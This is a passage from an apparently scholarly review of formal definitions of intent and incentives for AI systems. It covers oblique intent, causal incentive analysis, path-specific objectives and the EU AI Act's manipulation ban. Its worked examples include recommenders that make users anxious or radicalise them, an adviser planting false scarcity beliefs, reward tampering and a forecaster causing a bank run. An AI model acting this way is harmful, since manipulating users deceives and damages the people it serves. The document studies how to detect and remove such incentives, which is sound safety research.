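Guaranteeing either the payout or the explosion, which leads to the payout, removes the owner's reason to plant the bomb. Each is a minimal set by itself, so he intends both. Guaranteeing the deaths still leaves shopping worth 99 less than planting the bomb, whatever the value of *k*. The payout and the deaths together satisfy the inequality, but they are not a minimal set because the payout is enough alone. The owner therefore does not intend the deaths. Ashton reaches the same verdict by guaranteeing the payout, the explosion, the bomb's presence on the plane and the deaths together, but that set is not minimal either.

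The deaths would be a side effect even if the owner were indifferent to them (*k* = 0). If he mildly welcomed them (*k* = 0.5), planting the bomb would be worth 100.5, and he would still go shopping if the payout were guaranteed. But if the deaths were worth 10 to him, planting the bomb would be worth 110, and he would plant it even if the payout were guaranteed. Unless the explosion or the bomb's presence were guaranteed, he would then go shopping only if both the payout and the deaths were guaranteed, so he would intend the deaths. Whether he intends them depends on whether the deaths alone would be worth giving up the shopping trip.

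### Ashton's definition of oblique intent

Ashton adds oblique intent to the existing definitions instead of widening them. Suppose that an agent does *a*, intending to bring about an outcome *o*. The agent obliquely intends a side effect *s*, which must concern different variables from *o*, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *Side effect of the action:* P(*s* if the agent does *a*) > *C*
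- *Side effect of success:* P(*s* and *o* if the agent does *a*) ÷ P(*o* if the agent does *a*) > *C*

The probabilities are the agent's own, and *C* is a threshold between 0 and 1 that has to be close to 1 to match the legal idea of virtual certainty. If the bomb is sure to explode, the passengers' deaths have a probability of 1 and meet both conditions.

Ashton uses a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of detonating to show why the condition about success is needed. With *k* at −10, planting it has an expected utility of 0.015 × 90 = 1.35, so the owner still prefers it to shopping. The probability that the passengers die is only 0.015, far below any plausible threshold. But he gets his payout only if the plane explodes and kills them, so the probability that they die given success is 0.015 ÷ 0.015 = 1, and he therefore obliquely intends their deaths.

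Without this condition, the owner could escape a finding of oblique intent by using an unreliable bomb, although he would still directly intend to collect the money. The *Woollin* direction and the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge both depend on how certain the harm was, given what the defendant did, so neither clearly covers this case. A Home Office draft bill does, because it includes results that the person knows would occur in the ordinary course of events if he achieved his purpose.

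The owner's state of mind is the same if the bomb turns out to be a dud, or if the police sold him a fake that he believed might explode. In both cases, under Ashton's analysis, he still obliquely intended to kill.

The definition uses the agent's utility function only to identify the directly intended outcome. For a side effect of the action, an investigator may need to know only that the agent wanted something else, not exactly what it wanted. This could make oblique intent easier to establish in a trained system, whose utilities are hard to discover. But the investigator still needs the system's predictions. Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns how good actions are without learning to predict their results, may provide no explicit predictions to inspect.

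Because the definition classifies effects by how certain they are, it includes many that nobody would call intended. For example, Ashton observes that the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. The formula also includes events that the agent has no influence over. If the sun is certain to rise the next morning, its rising meets the condition for a side effect of the action. Ashton's verbal version of the definition avoids this by requiring that the action cause the result, and the formula needs the same restriction.

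A high probability threshold makes oblique intent narrower than Jeremy Bentham, who coined the phrase, meant it to be. He imagined a hunter who shoots at a stag, knowing that he is just as likely to hit the king, and kills the king. Bentham concluded that the hunter did so intentionally, but obliquely. Under Ashton's definition, the hunter did not obliquely intend the king's death, because it had a probability of at most one half and was not a consequence of hitting the stag.

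For a system with many users, whether a harm counts as obliquely intended can also depend on how the modeller describes it. Suppose a recommender's policy has a 1 per cent chance of making any given user ill, independently of the others. The recommender does not obliquely intend to make any particular user ill, but with 1,000 users the chance that at least one falls ill is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.9 per cent, so it does obliquely intend that somebody falls ill. Almost any small risk becomes a virtual certainty if a system takes it often enough. Lawyers usually treat taking such risks as recklessness, which depends on whether the risk was justified as well as on how large it was.

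Emergencies cause a different problem. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and has a 2 per cent chance of surviving with it. Death is nearly certain, but the surgeon aims at survival, which is the opposite value of the same variable. Ashton requires a side effect to concern different variables from the aim, which excludes the death.

This protection depends on the choice of variables. The legal scholar J. C. Smith described a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injuries but that the fire would kill the child. If the model has one variable for whether the child dies and another for injuries from the fall, the father obliquely intends the injuries. Ashton accepts that no theory of intent can handle some of these cases, and that defences such as necessity have to excuse the conduct instead.

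### Seven requirements for a definition

Ashton listed twelve requirements that a definition of intent for algorithms should meet to be compatible with criminal law, and later reduced them to seven. The table compares them with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of "intention to bring about" and Ward and colleagues' definition of "intentionally causing".

| Requirement | Intention to bring about | Intentionally causing |
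|---|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | not always | yes |
| The result need not be likely | yes | usually |
| The agent's own view of causes and probabilities decides | yes | yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | yes | not in a single setting |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | yes, in the standard examples | yes, in the standard examples |
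| Side effects can be obliquely intended | no | no |
| Intending the result of a future act requires commitment to that act | only through a strategy | only through a policy |

The definition of "intention to bring about" fails the requirement of foresight when it counts an outcome that the agent cannot influence, such as a recommender's user falling asleep. The definition of "intentionally causing" handles most cases where an agent aims at an unlikely outcome. For example, the owner of the unreliable bomb intentionally causes the payout in the rare settings where the bomb explodes. But this definition can exclude an outcome in an unlikely setting if guaranteeing that outcome in the likelier settings would already remove the agent's reason to act.

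Ward and colleagues' definition requires success, which reflects the law of attempts. Under this definition, an assassin who misses has not intentionally caused a death, so to show intent a prosecutor would have to point to other settings in which the same policy succeeds.

The requirement that an agent who intends an end also intends the means to it agrees with a 1960 English ruling. A man had bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, even though his ultimate purpose was the opposite. Because the requirement applies only from ends to means, it does not rule out the odd verdict that the student intends to get good grades but not the job that follows from them.

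Neither definition includes side effects, so both need Ashton's addition. For future acts, he proposes a separate notion of ulterior intent. An agent has ulterior intent if it would intend a result in some foreseeable situation and is already committed to acting that way if that situation arises. A system deployed with a fixed policy is arguably committed to everything the policy prescribes. Ashton notes the awkward implication that such a system might be attempting a crime from the moment it is deployed, just because it would commit the crime in some circumstances.

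Ashton's first definition of direct intent does not reliably separate aims from side effects. It requires that the agent had a choice, can observe the result and foresees that its action could cause it. The agent must also aim at the result, but Ashton allowed this aim to be implicit, which required only that some alternative action be less likely to cause the result. He argued that courts do the same when they infer intent from conduct. But shopping is less likely to kill the passengers than planting a bomb, so the owner who plants the bomb directly intends their deaths. By the same reasoning, a driver directly intends every accident that staying at home would have made less likely. Ashton later replaced the clause with a counterfactual one, under which an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen another action had this one been unable to produce that result.

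### How people judge side effects

The experiments behind the 2015 definition tested judgements about trolley problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that participants were more willing to allow pulling the lever when more people were on the main track, or when the only person there was the agent's brother instead of a stranger. This suggests that people consider what an outcome is worth to the agent. It is weak evidence about whether they separate aims from side effects as the definition does, because any theory that weighs benefits against harms would predict that saving more people makes the act more acceptable. According to Ashton, the 2015 work also compared people's inferences about intent with the formal definition, which is a more direct test.

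Intention affects some moral judgements more than others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Fiery Cushman (2008), who found that people's judgements of how wrong an action is depend largely on the agent's mental state, while their judgements of how much punishment the agent deserves also depend on what the action caused. A definition of intention could therefore match judgements of wrongness well and still predict judgements of punishment badly.

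The best-known evidence on how people judge side effects comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe presented short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a company chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He replies that he does not care at all about the harm and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

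Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 participants and found the same asymmetry.

None of the formal definitions reproduces this result. The chairman values only profit in both stories. He would still start the programme if the environmental effect were guaranteed to happen either way, so by the counterfactual test he intends neither the harm nor the benefit. He also knows in both stories that the effect will follow, so by Ashton's definition he obliquely intends both. The definitions classify both effects the same way because the chairman's utilities and probabilities are the same in both stories. The stories differ in how other people value the effect.

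A defender of the counterfactual test can reply that Knobe asked about intentional action, whereas the definitions concern only the intention with which someone acts. Someone who says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally can consistently add that he did not start the programme in order to harm it. On this view, Knobe's result is not a counterexample, but it still matters to anyone who reports the output of such a test to a jury or the public, because "The system did not intend the harm" can be correct by the definition and still sound false to most of the people who hear it.

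Researchers disagree about why the asymmetry arises. Knobe proposed that moral judgement influences whether people regard an effect as intentional. Edouard Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, suggested that people see the harm as a drawback the chairman accepted for the sake of a benefit, and that they regard such drawbacks as intentional. In his experiment, a customer orders a large drink and hears either that the price has gone up by a dollar or that the drink comes in a commemorative cup. The customer says he does not care and buys it. About 95 per cent of participants said he intentionally paid the extra dollar, but only 45 per cent said he intentionally got the cup, although neither effect was morally significant.

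If Machery is right, ordinary judgement is close to oblique intent restricted to bad side effects. A formal version could require that a side effect be virtually certain and have negative value. For the plane owner, that value could be his own *k*. The chairman assigns no value to the environment, so the modeller would have to take one from elsewhere, perhaps from the people affected or a social norm.

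### Manipulation in the EU AI Act

European lawmakers had to decide whether the AI Act's ban on manipulation should depend on a system's aims or its effects. The European Commission's 2021 draft prohibited subliminal techniques that a system deploys "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour and that cause or are likely to cause harm. Read literally, this covered only systems that aimed at the distortion. The European Parliament adopted wording in June 2023 that added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and covered techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour (quoted in Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*).

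The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, keeps both changes. Article 5(1)(a) applies to techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29 adds that the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. The ban goes beyond oblique intent because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the distortion as virtually certain.

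Purpose still matters, because the Act prohibits a technique that distorts behaviour only if it is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Franklin and colleagues propose a behavioural reading of "purposefully". Under this reading, a system aims for an outcome through an action if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that the action will lead to it and gains from the outcome.

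By this standard, a recommender that makes its users anxious because anxiety keeps them watching does so purposefully, provided it can recognise and predict the anxiety. If the anxiety does not affect viewing time, the recommender gains nothing from it, so it is not an aim. However, the standard is looser than the counterfactual test because the gain need not have been a reason to act. The plane owner who would mildly welcome the deaths gains 0.5 from them and meets all four conditions, even though he would have gone shopping instead if the insurer were going to pay anyway.

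## Incentives to control a variable, and training that removes them

The definitions of intention apply to a policy, so a designer cannot use them before the system exists, but can still analyse the task. If a recommender would get more utility by making its users anxious, training it on that task may well produce a system that aims to make them anxious. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of incentive in structural causal influence models, which Ward and colleagues later used to define intention.

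### The instrumental control incentive

Under an older concept, a variable has value of control if an agent could get more utility by being free to set it however it liked. This is true of too many variables to predict what an agent will do. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) raise this problem for a closely related concept in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A chess program, for example, would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. An agent has an instrumental control incentive only for variables it can influence, and only if that influence makes a difference to its utility.

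A task contains an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy π, there is an observation *o* that can occur and a decision *d* such that

EU(π with *X* as under *d*, given *o*) ≠ EU(π, given *o*)

The right side is the expected utility of following π after observing *o*. On the left side, the agent still follows π, but *X* takes the value that *d* would have given it. The agent's decision still has all its other effects. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision influences the world only through *X*, and the other influences it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the task contains an incentive to control *X*.

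Suppose a recommender system shows a comedy to a user who prefers comedy. If we keep the comedy but set whether she watches to what it would have been had the system shown a drama, she does not watch, and the utility falls from 1 to 0. The same happens if the system shows her addictive content instead of the comedy, so the task contains an incentive to control whether she watches. Now suppose addictive content makes her anxious, but her mood does not affect whether she watches. Replacing her mood in the same way does not change the utility, so there is no incentive to control it. This holds even if every optimal policy makes her anxious, because the definition ignores side effects. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for a tendency to influence a variable either as a means to utility or as a side effect.

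### The same criterion for incentives and intentions

Designers rarely know all the equations of a task, but they often know which variables can influence which, since much of this follows from how they built the system and chose its objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that whether an incentive is possible can be determined from the graph alone. A graph with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility variable that passes through *X*. "Allows" means that at least one choice of equations and probabilities for that graph produces the incentive.

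Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intention. Their soundness theorem states that if an agent, under any policy, intentionally causes an outcome of *O*, then the graph has a directed path from the decision through *O* to utility. The path from the decision to *O* is necessary because an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that its decision does not influence, such as a recommender's user falling asleep. The path from *O* to utility follows from minimality. Without it, guaranteeing *O* cannot change the agent's utility, so *O* cannot belong to a minimal set.

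Conversely, the completeness theorem establishes that for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities gives a model in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome of *O* under some policy. Ward and colleagues construct such a model by letting each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that a "high" decision leads to high utility and a "low" decision to low utility. The agent chooses "high", and every policy in the reference set chooses "low". Guaranteeing that *O* is high would make the reference policies just as good as the agent's, so the agent intends *O* to be high.

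The soundness theorem is more useful to a designer than the completeness theorem. If mood has no influence on watching or on any other source of utility, then no policy can intentionally make users anxious. This holds for any probabilities and any reference set, although the choice of reference set can reverse many other verdicts. Completeness means only that no sharper criterion can be based on the graph alone. An agent in a particular model with a path from mood to utility may still lack the intention.

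Even the negative result depends on using the right graph. Intention depends on the agent's beliefs, so a recommender that wrongly treated anxious users as more likely to watch could aim to influence their anxiety, although the real environment contains no such path. The criterion also assumes a single decision, with nothing else adapting to it. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe a common reinforcement learning design where this assumption fails. An "actor" chooses actions to get good scores from a "critic", which learns to predict the rewards that follow each action. The score depends on the action itself and not on its effects, so the graph has no path from the actor's decision through the state of the world to the score. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the real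 rewards.

### Incentives without intentions, and intentions without incentives

An incentive is a property of a task and exists before any system attempts it, whereas an intention belongs to a particular policy and the reasons for choosing it. Suppose that in the recommender example addictive content still holds every user by making her anxious, but a video matching her preference now holds her only 80 per cent of the time. Always showing addictive content then has an expected utility of 1 and matching preferences has 0.8, so addictive content is the only optimal choice. If the user stayed as calm as she would be under an ordinary video, addictive content would not hold her, and the utility would fall from 1 to 0. The task therefore contains an incentive to control her mood.

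A recommender trained on this task might still learn only to match preferences, which leaves its users calm. In that case, it would not intend to make anyone anxious. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited data, insufficient training, low capacity, or training that settles on a local optimum. They suggest that a notion of intent could help identify the systems that reliably act on such incentives.

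An agent can also have the intention without the incentive. In the original version of the example, matching preferences is optimal too, and under that policy the user watches regardless of her mood. The definition of an incentive requires her mood to make a difference under every optimal policy, so the task contains no incentive to control it. But if the system has learned the addictive policy, it intentionally causes her anxiety when the alternative is to show everyone drama. To rule out the intention, a designer would need a graph with no path through mood, not just equations that create no incentive.

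An optimal agent does not aim at everything it has an incentive to control. The definition requires only that the agent's utility would be different if the variable took the value it would have had under another decision, and that utility can be higher. The owner who bombs his plane gains 100 from the insurance payout and loses 10 from the deaths on board, for a total of 90. If he bombed the plane but the deaths were as they would be had he gone shopping, he would get 100. He has an instrumental control incentive on the deaths only because he would rather avoid them. A list of such incentives therefore includes effects the agent would rather avoid as well as its likely aims.

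| Case | Path through the harm | Incentive to control it | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety does not affect watching; system shows addictive content | no | no | no |
| Anxiety holds viewers, matching always works; system shows addictive content | yes | no | yes |
| Anxiety holds viewers, matching works 80% of the time; system matches preferences | yes | yes | no |
| Anxiety holds viewers, matching works 80% of the time; system shows addictive content | yes | yes | yes |
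| Owner bombs his plane, passengers die | yes | yes | no |

The two notions can also come apart for a self-fulfilling forecast, which helps to bring about the event it predicts.

### Path-specific objectives

Training tends to favour whatever the task rewards, so one way to prevent an unwanted aim is to change the task so that it no longer rewards that aim. Everitt and colleagues do this for a recommender that could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make people's clicks easier to predict. They replace the reward for actual clicks with a reward for the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but the system still has an incentive to show posts that the user would like.

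The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If engineers kept retraining the model on people whose opinions the posts had already changed, the system would again be rewarded for influencing opinions, much as the actor is rewarded through the critic for influencing the world.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method for what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily damage. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since designers may have no defensible way to rank them, or may think it wrong to build a ranking into a machine. Another example is an asset's market price, which the law may forbid a trader to influence deliberately. The reward mechanism can also be delicate,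 because a system that tampered with it might also disable any penalty for tampering.

The method has four steps:

1. The designer divides the state of the environment into a delicate part *Z* and the rest, and draws a graph of how actions, both parts of the state and rewards influence one another over time.
2. The designer chooses a default action *ā* and forecasts how *Z* would develop after it.
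3. For each action *a* that the system could take, a simulation computes the return (the sum of the rewards) as if *Z* had followed the forecast and everything else had responded to *a*.
4. Training then favours the actions with the highest return computed in this way.

The path-specific objective for *a* is thus, up to a constant,

*U*(*a* now, policy π afterwards, with *Z* as under *ā*)

Here π is the policy that the system currently expects to follow at later steps. Fixing it reduces a long task to one decision, to which the graphical criterion applies. The constant is the return from the default action, and subtracting it does not affect which action is best. In the graph for this calculation, no arrow leads into *Z* from the action or from anything it influences, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on *Z*. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent does not intend,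 in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, to affect the delicate state. Their approach differs from methods that train an agent to leave part of the world unchanged.

In an example that illustrates the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An agent trained on the ordinary return pushes the person and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as delicate and the simulation keeps it as it was at the moment of decision, pushing does not clear the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

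The trained agent still observes where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that takes a random action 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, this agent takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, compared with 1 for the careful agent, which never barges. To score the agents by what the designers wanted, Farquhar and colleagues subtracted 11 for barging. The ordinary agent then gets −1, the careful agent 1 and the accident-prone one 0.9. The designers could have included that penalty in the reward in this small example, but the method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

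### The choice of default

A default plays a similar part here to the reference set in the definitions of intention, except that it affects what the system learns as well as how an observer describes it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain the forecast for *Z*:

- *Policy baseline.* Simulate how *Z* would develop if a trustworthy default policy made the decisions. They consider this the most principled option, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
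- *State baseline.* Use a rule for how *Z* tends to change by itself.
- *Fixed state.* Leave *Z* as it is at the start, which is reasonable if it would have changed little anyway.

A forecast removes the incentive if and only if it does not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. A bad forecast can meet this condition and still teach the system the wrong behaviour. For example, the recommender's addictive videos hold people by making them anxious. If its default is an existing recommender that makes everyone anxious, the simulated users are anxious and watch whatever the system shows them. Every policy then scores 1, so training does not favour matching users' preferences. With a default that leaves users calm, matching their preferences scores 0.8 and addictive content scores 0.

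Several earlier proposals are versions of the same method with different defaults. The redesign with predicted clicks uses a fixed state as its default, because it freezes the model of the user's preferences. A proposal to prevent reward tampering also uses a fixed state. It has the agent's current reward function evaluate all future states, including those where the agent has rewritten that function.

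### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends articles, and a user clicks with a probability given by her current interest in that type of article. Each click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, meaning they visit more often, and all users become more interested in the types of article they see.

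The networks learn by gradient descent over 2,000 steps, making ten recommendations at each step. Every ten steps, copies of the networks with the best scores replace those with the worst. This selection favours networks whose users have become easier to predict, so it can reward changing the users as well as learning to predict them.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but loyalty as acceptable to influence, assuming that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service. They then replaced the score used for selection with a path-specific one. The fixed-state version calculated this score with the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user came to like her favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

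Across 100 runs with different random seeds, preferences drifted from their starting point more slowly under all three versions than under ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the rate at which loyalty changed stayed about the same, and the extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which moves the networks between environments at every step so that they do not benefit from the changes they cause. In this experiment, this remedy reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it improved accuracy, and the drift became larger.

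Preferences also drifted when the recommendations were completely random, although a random recommender has no objective. Accurate recommendations increased the drift, because they showed people topics they already liked more often, which strengthened those interests. The path-specific score removed the reward for changing users, but it could not stop users from changing in response to what they saw. The experiment supports the claim that part of the drift came from the incentive. It provides little evidence of how large that part would be on a real platform, because the simulation assumes that exposure increases interest and gives the designers exact knowledge of every user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues also could not measure whether users ended up better off, since they did not know which preferences would have been desirable.

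### Harms that are not means

The recommender example shows why removing an incentive may not remove a harm. Suppose again that matching videos keep users watching 80 per cent of the time and addictive ones always do. The table compares the model in which anxiety keeps users watching with the one in which it is a by-product. The path-specific returns treat mood as delicate and use a default that leaves users calm.

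| Policy | Ordinary return (either model) | Path-specific return if anxiety holds viewers | Path-specific return if anxiety is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| match preferences | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| always addictive | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If users' anxiety is a means of getting them to watch, the new objective makes matching their preferences the better policy. If the anxiety is only a by-product, addictive content remains the best policy and everyone still becomes anxious. The ordinary return is the same in both models, so this difference alone determines how the method affects users.

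Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not under careless or rough handling. Similarly, requiring users to type "delete" in full before erasing a project protects it from accidents but not from an attacker. The method suits systems where accidents are rare but a deliberate attempt would succeed.

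Stability is hard to establish. One harmful example refutes it, but nobody can test every way a system might behave without aiming at the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward mechanism that engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. Their own example of how stability can fail makes the assumption doubtful for political preferences. The content that most interests a user, given her existing worldview, might also be the content that radicalises her. A recommender that chose content only for its interest could then radicalise her as reliably as one that aimed to. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work. If a designer suspects such effects, Carey's broader notion of an impact incentive fits the problem better than an incentive to control.

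### Estimating the objective, and what remains after training

A designer usually cannot calculate a path-specific return from real data, because no experiment can measure it. What someone reads today affects her clicks tomorrow directly, for example because she has already seen a story, and also indirectly, by changing her preferences. The path-specific return should include only the direct effect. Measuring it would require a user who has read today's articles but whose preferences have developed as if she had read something else, and no experiment can create that situation. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), which states that an experiment cannot identify the effect if the action influences some variable that in turn influences the return along both a path to be kept and a path to be cut. In Farquhar and colleagues' general model, this happens as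 soon as the effects extend beyond a single time step.

A simulation avoids the problem because its designer can set each variable separately. Outside a simulation, further assumptions can sometimes make an estimate possible. The method also needs a causal graph with suitable variables and at least partial observation of the delicate state, and a state that consists of beliefs is hard to observe. Deciding which parts of the world count as delicate is an ethical choice that can't be derived from the mathematics.

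Carroll and colleagues describe methods of this kind as hiding an incentive rather than removing it. In their terms, designers might remove an incentive by restricting the system's actions so that it cannot affect people in the relevant way, or perhaps by penalising such influence heavily. They hide it by optimising the system with a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of the user's state. The difference matters if the system keeps learning after deployment, because influencing users would still increase real clicks, and further training on those clicks would reward that influence again.

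Removing the incentive from the objective also leaves other sources of manipulation in place. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models trained on internet text seem to learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the people who wrote it. They therefore recommend examining the entire training setup, including the data, when assessing what a system has an incentive to do.

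## Applying the definitions to systems that only produce information

Forecasts and advice affect the world only through the people who read them. Some researchers hope to make very capable AI systems safer by limiting them to such outputs. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an "oracle AI" as a system that makes predictions about the world but does not autonomously pursue goals. Such a system can still intend effects under the formal definitions, because it can choose an output to influence what readers do. The three cases below apply the published definitions to invented numbers.

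### A forecast that cannot affect what it predicts

A weather system forecasts either rain or a dry day and gets a utility of 1 if the forecast is right. Tonight the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8. If the system forecasts rain, the organisers of a village fair will cancel it.

Forecasting rain has an expected utility of 0.8, and forecasting a dry day has 0.2. If the organisers were going to cancel anyway, forecasting a dry day would still have an expected utility of 0.2. The cancellation is a side effect by both definitions, even if the system can predict it with certainty. Different numbers would not change this, because the graph has no path from the cancellation to the score. The system does intend its forecast to be accurate, because guaranteeing a dry forecast the accuracy that a rain forecast would have had raises its expected utility to 0.8.

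*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the term "forecast-invariant" for a target whose distribution does not depend on the forecast, such as rain. For these targets, a designer can make honesty the only optimal policy by using a strictly proper scoring rule, because a forecaster then gets the highest expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

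The result depends on what the operator measures. A forecast doesn't change rainfall, but it can change flood damage, because people who expect a flood move their cars. A forecaster scored on flood damage therefore has a causal path from its readers' actions to its score. So does a weather forecaster scored by readers' ratings.

### Advice that sells

An adviser gets a reward of 1 if the reader buys a product, and it can send either a slanted or a neutral message. It cannot predict how a particular reader will respond.

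| Reader | Share of readers | Buys after slanted message | Buys after neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| would buy anyway | 40% | yes | yes |
| persuadable | 20% | yes | no |
| would never buy | 40% | no | no |

The slanted message is worth 0.6 and the neutral one 0.4, so the adviser sends the slanted message. If readers bought after the neutral message exactly as they do after the slanted one, the neutral message would also be worth 0.6. The adviser therefore intends to affect whether the reader buys, and since a purchase is the better outcome, it intends to bring about a purchase.

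Under Ward's definition, the adviser intentionally causes the purchase only for the persuadable fifth of readers, who make up a third of its customers. Guaranteeing the purchase for these readers alone already raises the neutral message to 0.6, and guaranteeing it for the others adds nothing. Randomly assigning the two messages could show how large the persuadable group is, if the slant deters nobody from buying, but not which readers belong to it.

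Suppose the slanted message works by convincing readers, falsely, that stock is running out. Guaranteeing this belief in persuadable readers would also raise the neutral message's value to 0.6, so the adviser intends the false belief as a means. The other four fifths of readers may believe the message too, but their false belief does not benefit the adviser, so it is a side effect. If they all believe it, an auditor who counted everyone with the false belief would find five times as many people as the adviser intentionally misled.

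The calculation would be the same if the message were accurate and told readers about a feature they needed. The definitions identify what the adviser aims at, but judging whether it acted wrongly requires further criteria.

### A forecast that makes itself true

A newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. In 30 per cent of settings, depositors rush to withdraw their money whatever the AI forecasts. In 60 per cent they do so only if it forecasts a run, and in 10 per cent they never do. A forecast of a run is therefore right with probability 0.9 and a forecast of no run with probability 0.7, so the AI forecasts a run.

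| What happens at the bank | "Run" is right | "No run" is right |
|---|---|---|
| depositors respond to the actual forecast | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| same as after a forecast of a run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| same as after a forecast of no run | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The formal test uses the second row. With events fixed as they would be after a forecast of a run, forecasting "no run" scores only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for forecasting a run. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the AI therefore does not intend to affect whether there is a run. Ward and colleagues allow the guarantee to cover only some settings. Guaranteeing the run makes "no run" wrong in the 60 per cent of settings where depositors respond to the forecast, and changes nothing elsewhere. Forecasting "no run" therefore never scores more than 0.7, which is still below 0.9, so the AI does not intend the run by this definition either.

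The third row gives the opposite result. If the forecast could not start a run, the AI would get more utility from forecasting no run (0.7) than from forecasting a run (0.3). The task also contains an instrumental control incentive, because replacing the event with what would have followed the other forecast lowers the AI's utility from 0.9 to 0.3.

### Two ways of having no impact

In their introduction, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. They later reject this simple test because of the bomb plot. An act can make no difference because the outcome would happen anyway or because it would not happen either way. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he gives up his plan whether Rufus would die anyway or survive anyway. The forecasting AI keeps its forecast if the run would happen anyway, but changes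 it if no run would happen whatever it forecast.

Before their formal definition, the two researchers describe two comparisons that suggest intention. In the first, the agent would prefer the alternative action if the outcomes were fixed at what its own action would produce. In the second, the agent prefers its own action's effect on those outcomes to the alternative's effect. The bank run satisfies the second comparison but not the first, which is the only one the formal definition keeps.

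The version of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2015 definition that rules out an outcome agrees with the informal explanation. If a run were impossible, "no run" would certainly be right and the AI would switch to that answer. However, this version must be restricted to effects of the agent's decision. Otherwise the weather system would count as intending the rain, since it would forecast a dry day if rain were impossible.

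A good argument for the formal verdict is that the AI values accuracy, not a run as such. If a run were coming anyway, the AI would forecast one even more confidently, whereas Bob would leave his garage alone if the insurer were sure to pay anyway. Similarly, a woman who goes jogging on a cold day for the exercise might stay at home if jogging didn't warm her up. But she would still go if she were going to be warm anyway, so she isn't jogging in order to get warm.

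But the bank run is part of the AI's reason for its forecast. Two thirds of its expected score comes from runs that the forecast causes, and without them it would have forecast the opposite. Calling the run a side effect would wrongly suggest to a bank regulator that the AI's influence on depositors played no part in its choice.

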